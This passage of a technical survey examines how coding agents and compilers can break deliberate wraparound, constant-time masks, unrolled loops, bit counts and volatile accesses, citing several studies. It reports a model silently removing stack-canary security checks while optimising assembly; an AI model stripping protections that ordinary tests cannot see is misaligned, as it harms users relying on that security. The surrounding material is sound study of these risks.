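Older models rarely added explicit checks where overflow would be a bug. In *SafeTrans*, Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues (2026) had six models, the best of them GPT-4o, translate 2,653 C programs to Rust. Only 0.15% of the correct translations used Rust's checked functions. When the researchers examined C programs that could overflow, they often found the same flaw in the Rust. They did not report how often the models used wrapping functions, so the study doesn't show how well the models preserved deliberate wraparound.

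### Deliberate wraparound and how a fix can break it

A hash function turns data such as a word into a number that a program can use to find the word's place in a table. Cook (2026), in *compiler_attributes*, a patch proposing new documentation for the Linux kernel, gives this line as an example of arithmetic that should wrap:

```c
hash = (hash * 31) + byte;
```

The program runs the line once for each letter. The kernel example uses 32 bits, but the effect is easier to follow with eight, where values run from 0 to 255. The letters of "cat" have the codes 99, 97 and 116. The value starts at zero, so the first letter makes it 99. The second gives 99 × 31 + 97 = 3,166, which wraps to 94. The third gives 94 × 31 + 116 = 3,030, which wraps to 214. The wraparound is useful here because it keeps the number small while every letter still affects it.

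Network protocols use wraparound to decide which of two numbered packets is newer. With eight-bit numbers, packet 255 comes just before packet 0, so packet 3 is newer than packet 250 although 3 is the smaller number. The usual test in C subtracts and then casts, like the timer check described earlier:

```c
if ((int8_t)(a - b) > 0)    /* a is newer than b */
```

For `a` = 3 and `b` = 250, the difference is −247, which becomes 9 when the cast reduces it to eight bits. The result is positive, so packet 3 is nine places newer than packet 250. The comparison works as long as the two numbers are within 127 places of each other.

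A reader who doesn't know about the wraparound may take either piece of code for a bug and try to fix it. The obvious fixes are to use a wider integer, to stop at the largest or smallest value (saturation), or to report an error:

| Arithmetic | Hash of "cat" | 3 − 250 | Is packet 3 newer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapping, as intended | 214 | 9 | yes |
| Wider integer | 98,262 | −247 | no |
| Saturating | 255 | 0 | no |
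| Checked | error at the second letter | error | no answer |

Widening the hash is sometimes harmless. If the program keeps only the lowest four bits to choose one of 16 buckets, both 214 and 98,262 lead to bucket 6. If it has ten buckets and uses the remainder after dividing by ten, 214 leads to bucket 4 and 98,262 to bucket 2. A new version of the program would then look in the wrong place for data the old version saved.

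Saturation is worse, and harder to detect. Once the hash reaches 255 it stays there, so every lower-case word of two or more letters gets the same hash. In the 32-bit version, every lower-case word of seven or more letters does. The hash table still returns the right answers, because it compares the whole word before accepting a match. But it now has to search one long list, so a program that was fast with a thousand entries may be unusable with a million. A functional test would pass, and a speed test might too if its words were short.

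In the packet comparison, an agent might remove the cast because it looks redundant. With eight-bit variables, C then computes −247, so the test treats packet 3 as older. C doesn't promote 32-bit variables, so their difference stays unsigned and the test becomes true for any two unequal numbers. TCP numbers its data with a 32-bit counter, so a short test transfer will seldom make the counter wrap.

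Some rewrites of such code are safe. Kernel programmers often let an addition wrap around, then detect it by testing whether the sum is smaller than one of the numbers added, as in `a + b < a`. A commenter on Corbet's article suggested a test that avoids wraparound, which for an unsigned `int` would be `a > UINT_MAX - b`. Another commenter, donald.buczek, found that GCC and Clang, the two main C compilers on Linux, produce the same machine code for both versions from the lowest optimisation level upwards. For unsigned integers, the choice between them affects only readability.

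Kernel developers have long wanted to distinguish intended wraparound from accidental wraparound. Cook (2026), in *types*, notes that kernel code has no unambiguous way to record which one an author meant, and proposes integer types that either always wrap or always trap (stop execution) on overflow. These types rely on a new Clang feature that applies this behaviour to a single type instead of the whole program. A programmer could use a wrapping type for code such as the hash above to mark its wraparound as intended, so checking tools and coding agents would not have to guess.

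Linus Torvalds objected to the trapping half of the plan, particularly to an example that called a trapping type "safe". He replied that "a dead machine is not a safe machine." Adding a check to arithmetic changes its behaviour, and in a kernel it can turn a slightly wrong statistic into a crash. According to LWN's *An API for handling arithmetic overflow*, the developers eventually agreed on a different interface.

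### Proving that a translation is correct

Testing can only sample a program's inputs. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (Kim, Ryu and Hong, 2026) describes a tool called R2C2 that tries to cover all of them. It compiles both programs to LLVM IR, an intermediate language that the Clang and Rust compilers share, and then looks for a proof that the Rust refines the C, meaning that the Rust program can do only what the C program is allowed to do. If the C program has undefined behaviour on some input, the Rust program may do anything from that point on and still count as a refinement.

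An AI agent writes each proof, and the proof assistant Rocq checks every step. Rocq will reject a faulty proof, so the agent doesn't need to be trustworthy.

Kim and colleagues had OpenAI's gpt-6-sol translate 519 short C programs, averaging 13 lines. R2C2 proved 486 of the translations correct for all valid inputs. It failed on seven because they used features it didn't support. For the other 26, it found an input on which the compiled C and Rust programs differed, but only three of these were real translation errors.

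One of the three errors involves the size of an integer. The C program stores a string's length in a 32-bit `int`, so a length of 4,294,967,299 wraps to 3, and the program processes only the first three characters. The Rust version stores the same wrong length but goes through the whole string, runs past the end of its array and panics. A four-gigabyte string is unlikely in ordinary use, but an attacker might supply one. The other two errors appear only when the computer runs out of memory.

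Signed overflow accounts for 20 of the 23 false alarms. In one example, the C code adds one to the largest `int` and uses the result as an array size. The compiled C happens to wrap and then treat the result as a large positive number, while the Rust treats it as negative and panics. The C standard allows any behaviour here, so Kim and colleagues don't count the difference as an error. That is right for standard C, but in a project that makes signed integers wrap, as the kernel does, the same difference could be a real bug. Hassnain also excludes undefined behaviour, so neither study can show how often models break deliberate wraparound in signed integers.

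The results suggest that models have become much better at this kind of translation. Hassnain tested 305 functions from VERT's released translations, which date from 2024, and found defects in 48 of them (16%). Kim and colleagues found three errors in a newer model's translations of 519 C programs, most of which come from the same benchmark. The two samples are not identical, but Kim and colleagues' proofs covered far more inputs than Hassnain's tests, so a more lenient check probably doesn't explain the newer model's lower error rate.

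R2C2 took an average of 24.2 minutes and cost an average of $3.05 for each of the 486 translations it proved correct. The most expensive, a program with three nested loops, took more than five and a half hours and cost $44.31. Kim and colleagues also tried a larger program, the 312-line reference code for the image format QOI. R2C2 took 12.6 hours to prove the translation of the file-reading function correct and 7.0 hours for the file-writing function. QOI stores an image's width and height as four bytes each and lets colour differences wrap around at 256, so a correct decoder needs both byte packing and deliberate wraparound.

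Like differential testing, these proofs cover a program's results but not its speed.

### Editing within one language

Some of these errors could occur only in translation. The byte-packing mistake arises because C widens a byte automatically where Rust does not, so an agent that moves the same line within a C program would not cause it. A translator must also rewrite every line, while an agent editing existing code can leave lines unchanged. The 160 defects are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would damage bit operations while tidying a C or Rust program.

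The reversed mask is different, since nothing about it depends on changing languages. The multiplication error also has a close equivalent within Rust:

```rust
h = h.wrapping_mul(31).wrapping_add(b);    /* before */
h = h * 31 + b;                            /* after  */
```

The second line is shorter and looks more like ordinary Rust. In a release build with default settings, it compiles to the same instructions as the first, but in a debug build it panics as soon as the hash overflows. Rust tests use a debug build by default, but an agent that made this edit and ran the project's tests might still see no problem, because the tests may hash only a few strings that are too short to overflow the hash.

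In some cases, the right edit depends on the language. Python's integers don't wrap, so Python programmers imitate a 32-bit hash by masking the result:

```python
h = (h * 31 + b) & 0xFFFFFFFF
```

Removing the mask in Python changes the hash and lets it grow without limit, but an agent can safely delete the same mask in C if `h` is a `uint32_t`, because the mask has no effect there.

Researchers have tested models on refactoring within one language, but apparently not on code that relies on bit operations or integer wraparound. The closest large test, by Dristi and Dwyer, used Python code and didn't involve fixed-width integers. The models broke 32% of whole programs, compared with 22% and 25% of the functions in two sets of short functions. Having more tests didn't help much, since the tests missed about the same share of faulty rewrites in the programs, which had about 21 tests each, as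 in one set of functions with only three each.

In *Multi-Agent Coordinated Method-Level Refactoring of Rust Code*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract, inline and move methods within three open-source Rust projects. On six tasks, all three complete workflows they tried passed every check at the first attempt. They then gave several groups of model reviewers six good patches and six that deliberately changed the program's behaviour. One panel of specialist reviewers caught all six bad patches but also rejected two good ones over unmeasured performance concerns. Moving a method doesn't change its arithmetic, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can recognise deliberate wraparound.

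*FrontierRefactor* (2026) tested agents on making existing code faster. Across 60 tasks, how often the agents preserved a program's behaviour was almost uncorrelated with how often they sped it up, and 19.3% of their submissions ran slower than the original. In one Python task, the new code behaved exactly like the old but ran about 5% slower because of unnecessary locking.

Researchers could test this directly, and fairly easily, by giving an agent a set of hash functions, masks and packet comparisons, asking it to tidy them in the same language, and comparing the old and new versions at the ends of each integer's range. For Rust, they would need to compare them in both debug and release builds. R2C2's method should also suit such edits, since much of its difficulty comes from relating how C and Rust store the same data, which edits within one language should largely avoid.

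## Branchless code, unrolled loops and bit counts

When an agent tidies branchless code, an unrolled loop or a bit count, the program usually still gives the right result, whereas a reversed shift or a missing cast gives a wrong number. Whether the machine code changes depends as much on the compiler as on the edit, because compilers undo some of these tricks and automatically apply others to plain code.

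### When a branch costs more than arithmetic

Suppose that, compared with a correctly predicted branch, a mispredicted one takes 15 more clock cycles and the branchless version takes two more. If the processor mispredicts a fraction *p* of the branches, mispredictions add an average of 15*p* cycles per branch. The two versions take equally long when 15*p* = 2, which gives *p* = 2/15, or about 13%. The branchless version is faster only above that rate. The break-even rate is 20% with a 10-cycle misprediction penalty and 10% with a 20-cycle penalty.

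The earlier example `sum += x & -(x >= 128)` adds only the values that are at least 128. If those values are scattered at random, the processor can do no better than to guess the more common outcome every time, and it is wrong whenever the rarer one occurs:

| Data | Wrong predictions | Extra cycles per value, branch | Extra cycles per value, branchless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted | almost none | about 0 | 2 |
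| 5% of values on the rarer side | 5% | 0.75 | 2 |
| 20% on the rarer side | 20% | 3 | 2 |
| Half on each side | 50% | 7.5 | 2 |

An agent that replaces the mask with an `if` could therefore speed up the program for one user and slow it down for another. A microbenchmark can also be misleading if it loops over the same few hundred random values, because the processor may learn the whole sequence and predict it almost perfectly, which it could not do with fresh data.

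The calculation also leaves out waiting time. A conditional move can't finish until the processor has the condition and both possible values. With a branch, the processor predicts the condition and continues without waiting for it. If the condition depends on a slow read from main memory and the prediction is usually right, the branch can be faster by far more than two cycles.

### How a compiler swaps the two forms

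All of this assumes that the machine code has the same form as the source, and often it doesn't. Tsoupidi, Troubitsyna and Papadimitratos (2024), in *Protecting Cryptographic Libraries against Side-Channel and Code-Reuse Attacks*, give several versions of one comparison, including these three:

```c
t = 0; if (pub == key) t = 1;                  /* branch                 */
t = (pub == key) ? 1 : 0;                      /* conditional expression */
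m = -(pub == key);  t = (1 & m) | (0 & ~m);    /* mask                   */
```

In the third version, every bit of `m` is 1 if the values match and 0 if they don't, so `m` selects either the 1 or the 0. The three versions give the same result, and the C standard lets the compiler use a branch or a conditional move for any of them. For example, the compiler can turn the second into a branch, although programmers often write it hoping for a conditional move.

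The mask is harder for a compiler to undo, but LLVM, the compiler framework behind Clang and Rust, sometimes does. *Breaking Bad* (Schneider, Lain and colleagues, 2024) traces how this happens. One stage of LLVM, InstCombine, simplifies short groups of operations. When a group builds a mask and uses it to choose between two values, InstCombine replaces the group with a single "select" operation. A later stage translates the select into instructions for the target processor. On x86-64 it sometimes becomes a conditional move, and on RISC-V and MIPS it can become a branch.

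Compilers can also turn branches into branchless code. At high optimisation levels, GCC and Clang can compile a plain `if` in the loop that adds values of at least 128 into branchless instructions that handle several values at once. In that case the agent's tidy version is as fast as the mask, and may be faster. But the compiler normally has no information about how predictable the data will be, so it relies on rules of thumb, and a programmer who has measured real data may know better. To find out whether replacing a mask with an `if` changes anything, someone has to compare the machine code or time both versions on realistic data.

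### When the output is right but the timing leaks a secret

Programmers also write branchless code to protect secret data, and then the break-even point is irrelevant. A branch that depends on a secret key can leak information even if the processor predicts it correctly 99% of the time and the branch makes the program faster.

Islam, Haider and colleagues found such a leak in their own code while developing an encryption library for small devices, as they report in *Zeppelin* (2026). The library uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a server calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Much of the work is arithmetic modulo a prime number *q*, in which every result has to end up between 0 and *q* − 1. After some steps a result *r* may be too large by up to one *q*, and the code has to subtract it:

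```c
if (r >= q) r -= q;                   /* first version */
t = r - q;  t += q & (t >> 63);       /* mask version  */
```

The mask version always subtracts *q*, then adds it back if the result is negative. Here `t` is a signed 64-bit integer, and shifting it right by 63 places leaves only copies of its sign bit. The library's primes have 27 bits, but the method is easier to follow with *q* = 17:

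| Step | r = 20 | r = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| `t = r - 17` | 3 | −12 |
| `t >> 63` | 0 (all bits 0) | −1 (all bits 1) |
| `17 & (t >> 63)` | 0 | 17 |
| Final `t` | 3 | 5 |

The `if` version gives the same two answers, 3 and 5, but the compiler turned it into a conditional branch, so the processor skipped the subtraction for 5 and performed it for 20. The library ran this code up to 16,384 times per operation when multiplying by the secret key, so the running time depended on the key. An attacker who could measure that time precisely might have learned something about the key, although Islam and colleagues don't report trying such an attack.

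They replaced the `if` with the mask and checked that the compiler produced straight-line code. The fix changed none of their five known-answer test results, which a Python version of the library, a simulator and the chip all had to reproduce bit for bit.

People wrote and fixed this code, but a coding agent could easily reverse the fix because `if (r >= q) r -= q;` is the idiomatic way to write the calculation. With the same compiler and settings, the leak would probably return. All five tests would still pass, although they are much stricter than most projects' tests and helped catch two serious errors elsewhere in the library.

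### How easily constant-time code breaks

Compilers have introduced similar leaks into widely used cryptographic libraries. Schneider and colleagues compiled eight of these libraries with many versions of GCC and LLVM, for six processor architectures and at up to seven optimisation levels, producing 5,716 working programs. They ran the programs in an emulator with different secret keys and compared the sequences of instructions and memory addresses. Excluding leaks already in the source code, they found that 429 programs (7.5%) had a branch that depended on the secret, and 368 (6.4%) accessed memory at an address that depended on it.

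One affected library was HACL*, whose developers had formally verified that its source code has no such leaks. On RISC-V and 32-bit x86, three LLVM versions turned one of its masks into a branch at every optimisation level except the lowest. In Botan, another library, the compiler introduced a leak without any mask to recognise:

```c
carry = R * (H1 & 1);
return (H0 >> 1) ^ carry;
```

Applying `^` (exclusive or) with zero leaves a number unchanged, so on RISC-V, LLVM added a branch that skipped this step whenever `carry` was zero. The value of `carry` depended on the secret.

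Some masks survived every compiler tested, including one in an implementation of the Poly1305 authentication code that several libraries share. But when Schneider and colleagues made small changes to that source without altering its meaning, leaks appeared. In one case they had only moved the mask calculation into its own function. An agent might do this ordinary refactoring to shorten a long function or name an obscure calculation. A reviewer checking that the agent had kept the mask would see nothing wrong, because the mask would still be in the source.

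A different constant-time technique relies on code with no purpose except to take time:

```c
if (pub == key) t = 1;
else _t = 1;
```

Nothing reads `_t`. The second assignment is there so that both paths take the same time. Tsoupidi and colleagues warn that a compiler may delete it as unused. An agent cleaning up unused variables would have the same reason to delete it. The researchers also report that only two of the eleven cryptographic libraries they examined, Botan and Mbed TLS, test the compiled code for timing leaks as part of development.

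Nobody seems to have measured how often agents break constant-time code. *Secure Coding Drift in LLM-Assisted Post-Quantum Cryptography Development* (2026) argues, without an experiment, that developers may accept model-written cryptography that works correctly but does not run in constant time.

The closest evidence concerns a different protection, the stack canary, which is a random value that a function checks before it returns in order to detect a buffer overflow. In *SuperCoder*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) gave models the assembly code (machine code in readable form) that GCC had produced for 200 small programs and asked for a faster version. Claude Opus 4 removed the canary in roughly a quarter of the programs. The check takes a little time and affects the output only if an overflow occurs, so ordinary tests can't detect its loss. These programs were solutions to programming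 puzzles, where the canary hardly matters, and the prompt didn't ask the model to keep security checks. Still, the model treated a protective check as wasted time, and a model that considers only speed and output could treat a constant-time mask the same way.

Compiler developers are working on a way to state the intention in the code. Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) describes a new Clang built-in function by the security firm:

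```c
result = __builtin_ct_select(condition, a, b);
```

The compiler has to turn this selection into branchless code for every processor. It uses a conditional move on x86-64, the equivalent instruction on 64-bit Arm, and masks on processors that have neither. An agent would also be less likely to mistake a call with this name for a clumsy `if`. Developers of several cryptographic projects told Trail of Bits that they wanted to use the function instead of their current assembly workarounds. It was under review in December 2025, and Alexandre (2026), in *[ConstantTime] Native ct.select support for ARM64*, was still revising part of it in late May 2026.

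### What loop unrolling gains and costs

The counting and jumping that unrolling saves usually takes little time on a modern processor. The larger gain comes from giving the processor independent work, as in these two ways of adding up an array of floating-point numbers:

```c
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) s += a[i];             /* one running total   */

for (i = 0; i < n; i += 4) {                   /* four running totals */
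    s0 += a[i];    s1 += a[i+1];
    s2 += a[i+2];  s3 += a[i+3];
}
s = (s0 + s1) + (s2 + s3);
```

The second version assumes that `n` is a multiple of four. On many desktop processors a floating-point addition takes about four cycles, but the processor can start a new one every cycle. In the first loop each addition needs the previous result, so 1,000 numbers take about 4,000 cycles. The second loop has four separate chains of additions, which the processor can overlap to finish in a little over 1,000 cycles, if memory can supply the numbers fast enough. Unrolling the loop while keeping a single total would save almost no time, because the chain would be just as long.

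Programmers seldom need to do this for integers. Integer addition gives the same result in any order, even when it wraps, so an optimising compiler can split the total automatically. An agent that rolls an integer sum back into a simple loop often does no harm and may help, because simple loops are easier for compilers to optimise.

Floating-point addition is different because the computer rounds after every step. A 32-bit floating-point number can represent 16,777,216 and 16,777,218 but not 16,777,217. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 therefore gives 16,777,216 again, and adding another 1 still changes nothing. If the program adds the two 1s together first, the total is 16,777,218. By default, GCC and Clang must keep the programmer's order, so they can't split one running total into four unless an option such as `-ffast-math` permits small changes in the result.

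If an agent merges the four totals into one, the loop may take up to four times as long, and the compiler can't restore the four totals under its default settings. The result may also differ slightly. A test that compares exact values could fail and reveal the edit, but tests of floating-point code usually allow a small error, so they would pass.

The main drawback of unrolling is larger code. A processor keeps recently used instructions in a small, fast instruction cache, and a long unrolled loop can push other code out of it. On a small device, the code may not fit at all. Much of the *Zeppelin* library's running time goes to a transform of 4,096 numbers, which needs eight versions, one for each of four primes in each direction. Islam and colleagues estimated that unrolling the whole transform would take about 640 KB per version, but the chip has only 511 KB of permanent storage. They instead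 unrolled a transform of 64 numbers and call it repeatedly from a loop. Each version takes about 5 KB, and all eight take up 40 KB.

Islam and colleagues found that 40 KB of unrolled code ran 11% to 15% slower from the chip's special fast instruction memory than through the ordinary instruction cache. They had expected it to run faster, and they attribute the result to the code running straight through without jumps, which lets the cache fetch it efficiently.

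They also timed a conventional version of the transform with ordinary loops. It took 794,231 cycles for each prime, compared with 284,282 for the unrolled version, and produced identical encrypted output. Unrolling accounts for only part of the difference, because the fast version also processes four numbers per instruction and skips unnecessary reductions. But the comparison shows how much speed a program could lose if someone replaced this code with the textbook algorithm.

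Models change loops when asked to make code faster. Wei and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 restructured loops in 68.2% of their 200 programs, a category that includes unrolling, reordering and other changes in control flow. It's unclear how much of this was unrolling, and agents seem to use loop techniques much less often in ordinary pull requests.

### Duff's device

The best-known unrolled loop in C is Duff's device, which Tom Duff invented in 1983 while working at Lucasfilm. It deals with the items left over when the number of items is not a multiple of the unrolling factor. This version copies four items per pass:

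```c
n = (count + 3) / 4;
switch (count % 4) {
case 0: do { *to++ = *from++;
case 3:      *to++ = *from++;
case 2:      *to++ = *from++;
case 1:      *to++ = *from++;
        } while (--n > 0);
}
```

The `switch` jumps into the middle of the loop, which C allows, although few readers expect it. To copy ten items, the program sets `n` to 3 and jumps to `case 2`. The first pass copies two items and the next two passes copy four each. The plain version is a single line:

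```c
for (i = 0; i < count; i++) to[i] = from[i];
```

In August 2000 the Linux developer Theodore Ts'o told the kernel mailing list that removing every instance of Duff's device from XFree86 4.0 had made the program half a megabyte smaller. XFree86 drew the graphical display on most Linux desktops. Ts'o said it also ran faster, because the smaller code made better use of the cache, and he credited the explanation to Jim Gettys, one of the original developers of the X Window System. Ts'o also said that branch prediction had improved and processors had become much faster relative to memory, so unrolling saved less than it once had.

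He gave the reduction in size but no timings, so it isn't clear how much faster the program became. The explanation is plausible, though, because each copy of the device saved a few cycles in its own loop but took cache space from the rest of the program. A microbenchmark of one loop could have made the device look worth keeping, because it wouldn't have measured the slowdown elsewhere.

Today an agent that replaces Duff's device with a plain loop will probably make the program faster or leave its speed unchanged. Compilers can turn the plain loop into a call to an optimised copying routine or into instructions that move many bytes at once. The jump into the middle of Duff's loop makes this much harder. The rewrite does change what happens when `count` is zero. The device copies four items, but the plain loop copies none, which is almost certainly what the programmer wanted.

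### Three ways to count bits

Programs count the 1 bits in an integer when they compare images, search databases or run some compact neural networks. The obvious method checks one bit at a time, which takes up to 32 passes for a 32-bit integer. Programmers who needed more speed often used a routine like this:

```c
x = x - ((x >> 1) & 0x55555555);
x = (x & 0x33333333) + ((x >> 2) & 0x33333333);
x = (x + (x >> 4)) & 0x0F0F0F0F;
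n = (x * 0x01010101) >> 24;
```

A parallel bit-counting routine counts the set bits in each pair of neighbouring bits, then adds those counts to get totals for groups of four, and so on. For the eight-bit number 10110110, the pair counts are 1, 2, 1 and 1. The totals for the two groups of four are 3 and 2, so the number has 5 set bits. The routine takes 12 operations for any 32-bit number.

The third option is the built-in call `__builtin_popcount(x)`, which compiles to a single instruction if the build settings allow it. The default settings for x86-64 don't, because the oldest x86-64 processors lack the instruction. GCC then calls a helper function from its library. That function is far slower than the instruction and may be slower than the four-line routine.

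An agent that replaces the four lines with the built-in call therefore usually improves the code, but it should check the build settings first. Sometimes the edit doesn't change the speed, because Clang can recognise the four-line routine and emit the single instruction for it. Compilers are less consistent with loops. Recent versions of GCC and Clang can recognise a loop that repeatedly clears the lowest 1 bit with `x &= x - 1`, but may not recognise one that checks each bit in turn. An agent that rewrites the first loop as the second to make it easier to read could replace one instruction with dozens.

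Two experiments show models replacing a simple loop that counts set bits. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, GCC at its highest optimisation level left the loop unchanged, but Claude Opus 4 replaced it with the single instruction `popcnt`. The replacement is correct on any processor that has the instruction, but the program would crash on one without it. They give no timing for this example. Their broader results call for caution, because only 51.5% of Claude Opus 4's rewritten programs passed their tests.

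The other experiment used a program that adds up the bit counts of every number from 1 to *k*. In *Agentic Code Optimization via Compiler-LLM Cooperation*, Mikek, Vashchilenko and colleagues (2026) gave it to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in two forms. Given the program in LLVM's intermediate language, the model replaced the inner loop with LLVM's bit-count operation, a change the compiler had not made by itself. The compiler then arranged for one instruction to handle four numbers.

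When the model saw the C source, it found a different algorithm. It worked out how often each bit position contains a 1 across the whole range. For *k* = 5, the lowest bit is set in 1, 3 and 5, the next in 2 and 3, and the next in 4 and 5, for a total of seven. For *k* = 1,000,000, the versions need roughly this many steps:

| Version | Steps |
|---|---|
| Original nested loops | 19 million |
| One bit-count operation per number | 1 million |
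| Four numbers at a time | 250,000 |
| One calculation per bit position | 20 |

The steps take different amounts of time, so the speedups would differ from these ratios, but the last version would still be the fastest by a wide margin. An agent that only replaced the inner loop with the fastest bit count would have missed most of the speedup.

*Automating Generation of Low Precision Deep Learning Operators* (2018) measures the effect of instruction choice in neural-network code that counts bits in groups of 32. Arm's bit-counting instruction counts each group of eight separately, and LLVM at the time needed 14 instructions to produce the 32-bit counts. The developers wrote a rule that did it in four. On a Raspberry Pi, this change alone made their general-purpose version of the calculation 2.7 times as fast. The figure applies to a 2018 compiler, and someone reading the rule today would have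 to check the current compiler's output to tell whether the rule is still needed.

The goal in all these examples was speed. They show that models can recognise a bit count and produce a faster version, but not what an agent would do with a hand-written bit count if someone asked it to make the code more readable.

### What agents know about equivalent bit patterns

*Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a more demanding task, improving LLVM itself. InstCombine, the stage that turned masks into selects, contains thousands of peephole optimisations, rules that replace a short group of operations with a more efficient equivalent. For each of 19 improvements that people had made to these rules, the researchers restored LLVM to its state before the change, gave coding agents the original problem report and asked them to write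 the improvement.

One report concerned the lowest bit of `4 >> x`. In binary, 4 is 100, so its only 1 reaches the lowest position when `x` is 2. The compiler can therefore replace the shift with the test `x == 2`. A related pattern starts with 15, or 1111 in binary. The lowest bit of `15 >> x` is 1 as long as `x` is less than 4:

| x | Lowest bit of `4 >> x` | Lowest bit of `15 >> x` |
|---|---|---|
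| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

The human developer's patch covered both patterns, for any power of two and any run of 1s in the lowest bits. An agent using OpenAI's Codex handled only the first pattern, which was the one in the report, and only for one of the two kinds of right shift.

Xu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 19 tasks, with three attempts at each. They checked the patches on thousands of variants of LLVM's own test cases, using one tool that proves whether a rewrite preserves a program's meaning and another that estimates its speed. The most common failure was a patch that was too narrow, which happened in 9 to 13 of the tasks, depending on the model. This is fairly harmless, since the compiler just leaves some code as it was.

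GPT-5.4 wrote a patch with no incorrect or slower rewrites in at least one of three attempts on 79% of tasks, and the other three models did so on 63% to 68%. Success rates were lower when the patch also had to match the speed of the human patch everywhere. The highest was 42%, from Gemini 3 Flash. Today's best models are newer than these four and would probably do better.

The more serious mistakes were rewrites that changed a program's meaning. GPT-5.4 mini produced at least one in each of seven tasks, GPT-5.4 in five, Gemini 3 Flash in four and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. The human patches had no such errors. In some cases an agent had ignored a condition that made the rule valid. For example, a compiler can replace an unsigned comparison with a signed one if both numbers have the same sign. Otherwise the result can be wrong, because −1 is less than 1 as a signed integer, but the same bits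 represent the largest possible value as an unsigned integer.

Another frequent mistake kept the result correct but made the program slower. Replacing a shift with a comparison saves time only if nothing else uses the shifted number. Otherwise, the compiler has to keep the shift and add the comparison. Agents got this condition wrong in four to six tasks, depending on the model, and people got it wrong too. In the comparison with human patches, 287 of the 288 human failures were rewrites estimated to be slower than the original code.

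In one task the agents found a better answer than the human developer. The program added the same one-bit number eight times. A one-bit integer wraps around at 2, so the total is always zero. The human patch still used a bit count to compute the total, while the agents' patches returned zero immediately. The agents' patches failed LLVM's tests, which checked for the bit count. Xu and colleagues submitted the improvement to LLVM, and its developers accepted it.

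The agents knew a lot about equivalent bit patterns, but most of their errors involved when a pattern could be used, such as whether another part of the program still needed an intermediate result. An agent tidying a hot path faces the same difficulty, because the reason for an odd line is often elsewhere in the program. The benchmark checked only meaning and estimated speed, so a new rule could pass and still help turn a constant-time mask in someone else's cryptographic library into a branch.

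## Volatile accesses and memory barriers

Deleting a memory barrier or the word `volatile` leaves every calculation in place, whereas a careless edit to a bit hack or an unrolled loop changes code that performs a calculation.

### A loop that waits for a device

A program controls a device such as a serial port through registers, which the processor reaches as if they were memory at fixed addresses. Suppose that the port sets the lowest bit of its status register when a byte arrives, and the program waits for that bit:

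```c
#define STATUS (*(volatile uint32_t *)0x40001000)    /* before */
#define STATUS (*(uint32_t *)0x40001000)             /* after  */

while ((STATUS & 1) == 0) { }
```

With `volatile`, the compiler must read the register on every pass. Without it, the compiler may assume that the value stays the same, because nothing in the loop writes to that address. It can then move the read out of the loop:

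```c
status = STATUS;
if ((status & 1) == 0)
    for (;;) { }
```

If the byte has already arrived, the program carries on. Otherwise it loops forever, checking an old value. The C standard also lets the compiler assume that a loop like this one eventually ends, so it may delete the loop, and the program will then read the byte before it has arrived.

The broken version usually works in a debug build, because the compiler still performs each read when optimisation is off. It can also pass a test on a laptop, where an ordinary variable replaces the register and the test sets the bit before the loop starts.

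Programmers sometimes leave out `volatile` where it is needed and add it where it isn't. In *Who Introduces and Who Fixes?*, Ferrão, Montagner and Azevedo (2025) ran an automatic checker on the work of 34 students in a course on programming small devices. Counting repeats of the same issue once, the checker found nine cases in which a variable shared with an interrupt handler (a function that the hardware can trigger at any moment) lacked `volatile`, which can break a program. It also found ten unnecessary uses of `volatile`, which cannot break a program.

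`volatile` also protects accesses that look pointless:

```c
DATA = 'O';
DATA = 'K';
```

When `DATA` is a serial port's data register, the two lines send "OK". If it were an ordinary variable, the first line would be dead code, because the second overwrites it. On some devices, even reading a register and ignoring the value has an effect, such as clearing an alarm. `volatile` stops the compiler from deleting these accesses, but an agent edits the source before the compiler runs, so the keyword protects them from the agent only if the agent understands it.

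### What `volatile` does not promise

Programmers sometimes use `volatile` for data shared between threads, but it guarantees much less than they expect. If `count` is volatile and holds 7, two threads that run `count++` at the same time can both read 7 and both write 8, which loses one increment. An atomic increment prevents this because no other thread can act on the variable halfway through.

Even a single volatile read in the source code can return a value the variable never held. A 32-bit processor typically needs two reads to fetch a 64-bit counter. If the counter goes from 4,294,967,295 to 4,294,967,296 between those two reads, the program can combine the old lower half with the new upper half and get 8,589,934,591.

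The compiler must keep `volatile` accesses in order relative to one another, but it may move non-volatile reads and writes past them. The processor may also reorder both kinds when they go to ordinary memory.

| | Compiler must perform each access | No thread sees it half done | Orders other accesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| `volatile` variable | yes | not guaranteed | no |
| C atomic variable, default settings | not guaranteed | yes | yes |
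| `READ_ONCE`, `WRITE_ONCE` | yes | yes, up to the processor's word size | no |
| Memory barrier | does not apply | does not apply | yes |

Linux kernel developers discourage `volatile` on variables. Kernel code normally protects shared data with locks, which already stop the compiler from relying on an out-of-date copy. Inside a lock, `volatile` only forces extra memory reads, and it can make readers think that access without the lock is safe. Code that accesses shared data without a lock can use `READ_ONCE` and `WRITE_ONCE`, which apply `volatile` to one access at a time and show readers which accesses need care. Drivers reach device registers through functions such as `readl()`.

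These marked accesses are easy to tidy away:

```c
p = READ_ONCE(dev->buf);  if (p) n = p->len;    /* before */
if (dev->buf) n = dev->buf->len;                /* after  */
```

The second line drops a seemingly unnecessary variable and uses the shared pointer twice, so the compiler may read the pointer from memory twice. If another thread sets it to null between the two reads, the check passes, and the program then dereferences a null pointer and crashes. Compilers usually merge the two reads, which hides the bug until a new compiler version or a nearby edit stops them from being merged.

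### Two small programs that reveal reordering

Processor designers and kernel developers study memory ordering with litmus tests, tiny programs each used to test whether one surprising result is possible. *Weak Memory Model Formalisms* (Su and Colvin, 2025) surveys the field and uses two of the best-known tests as examples. In both, all variables start at zero.

In the first program, core A writes some data and then sets a flag to announce it. Core B reads the flag and then the data:

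```c
/* core A */               /* core B */
WRITE_ONCE(data, 42);      r0 = READ_ONCE(ready);
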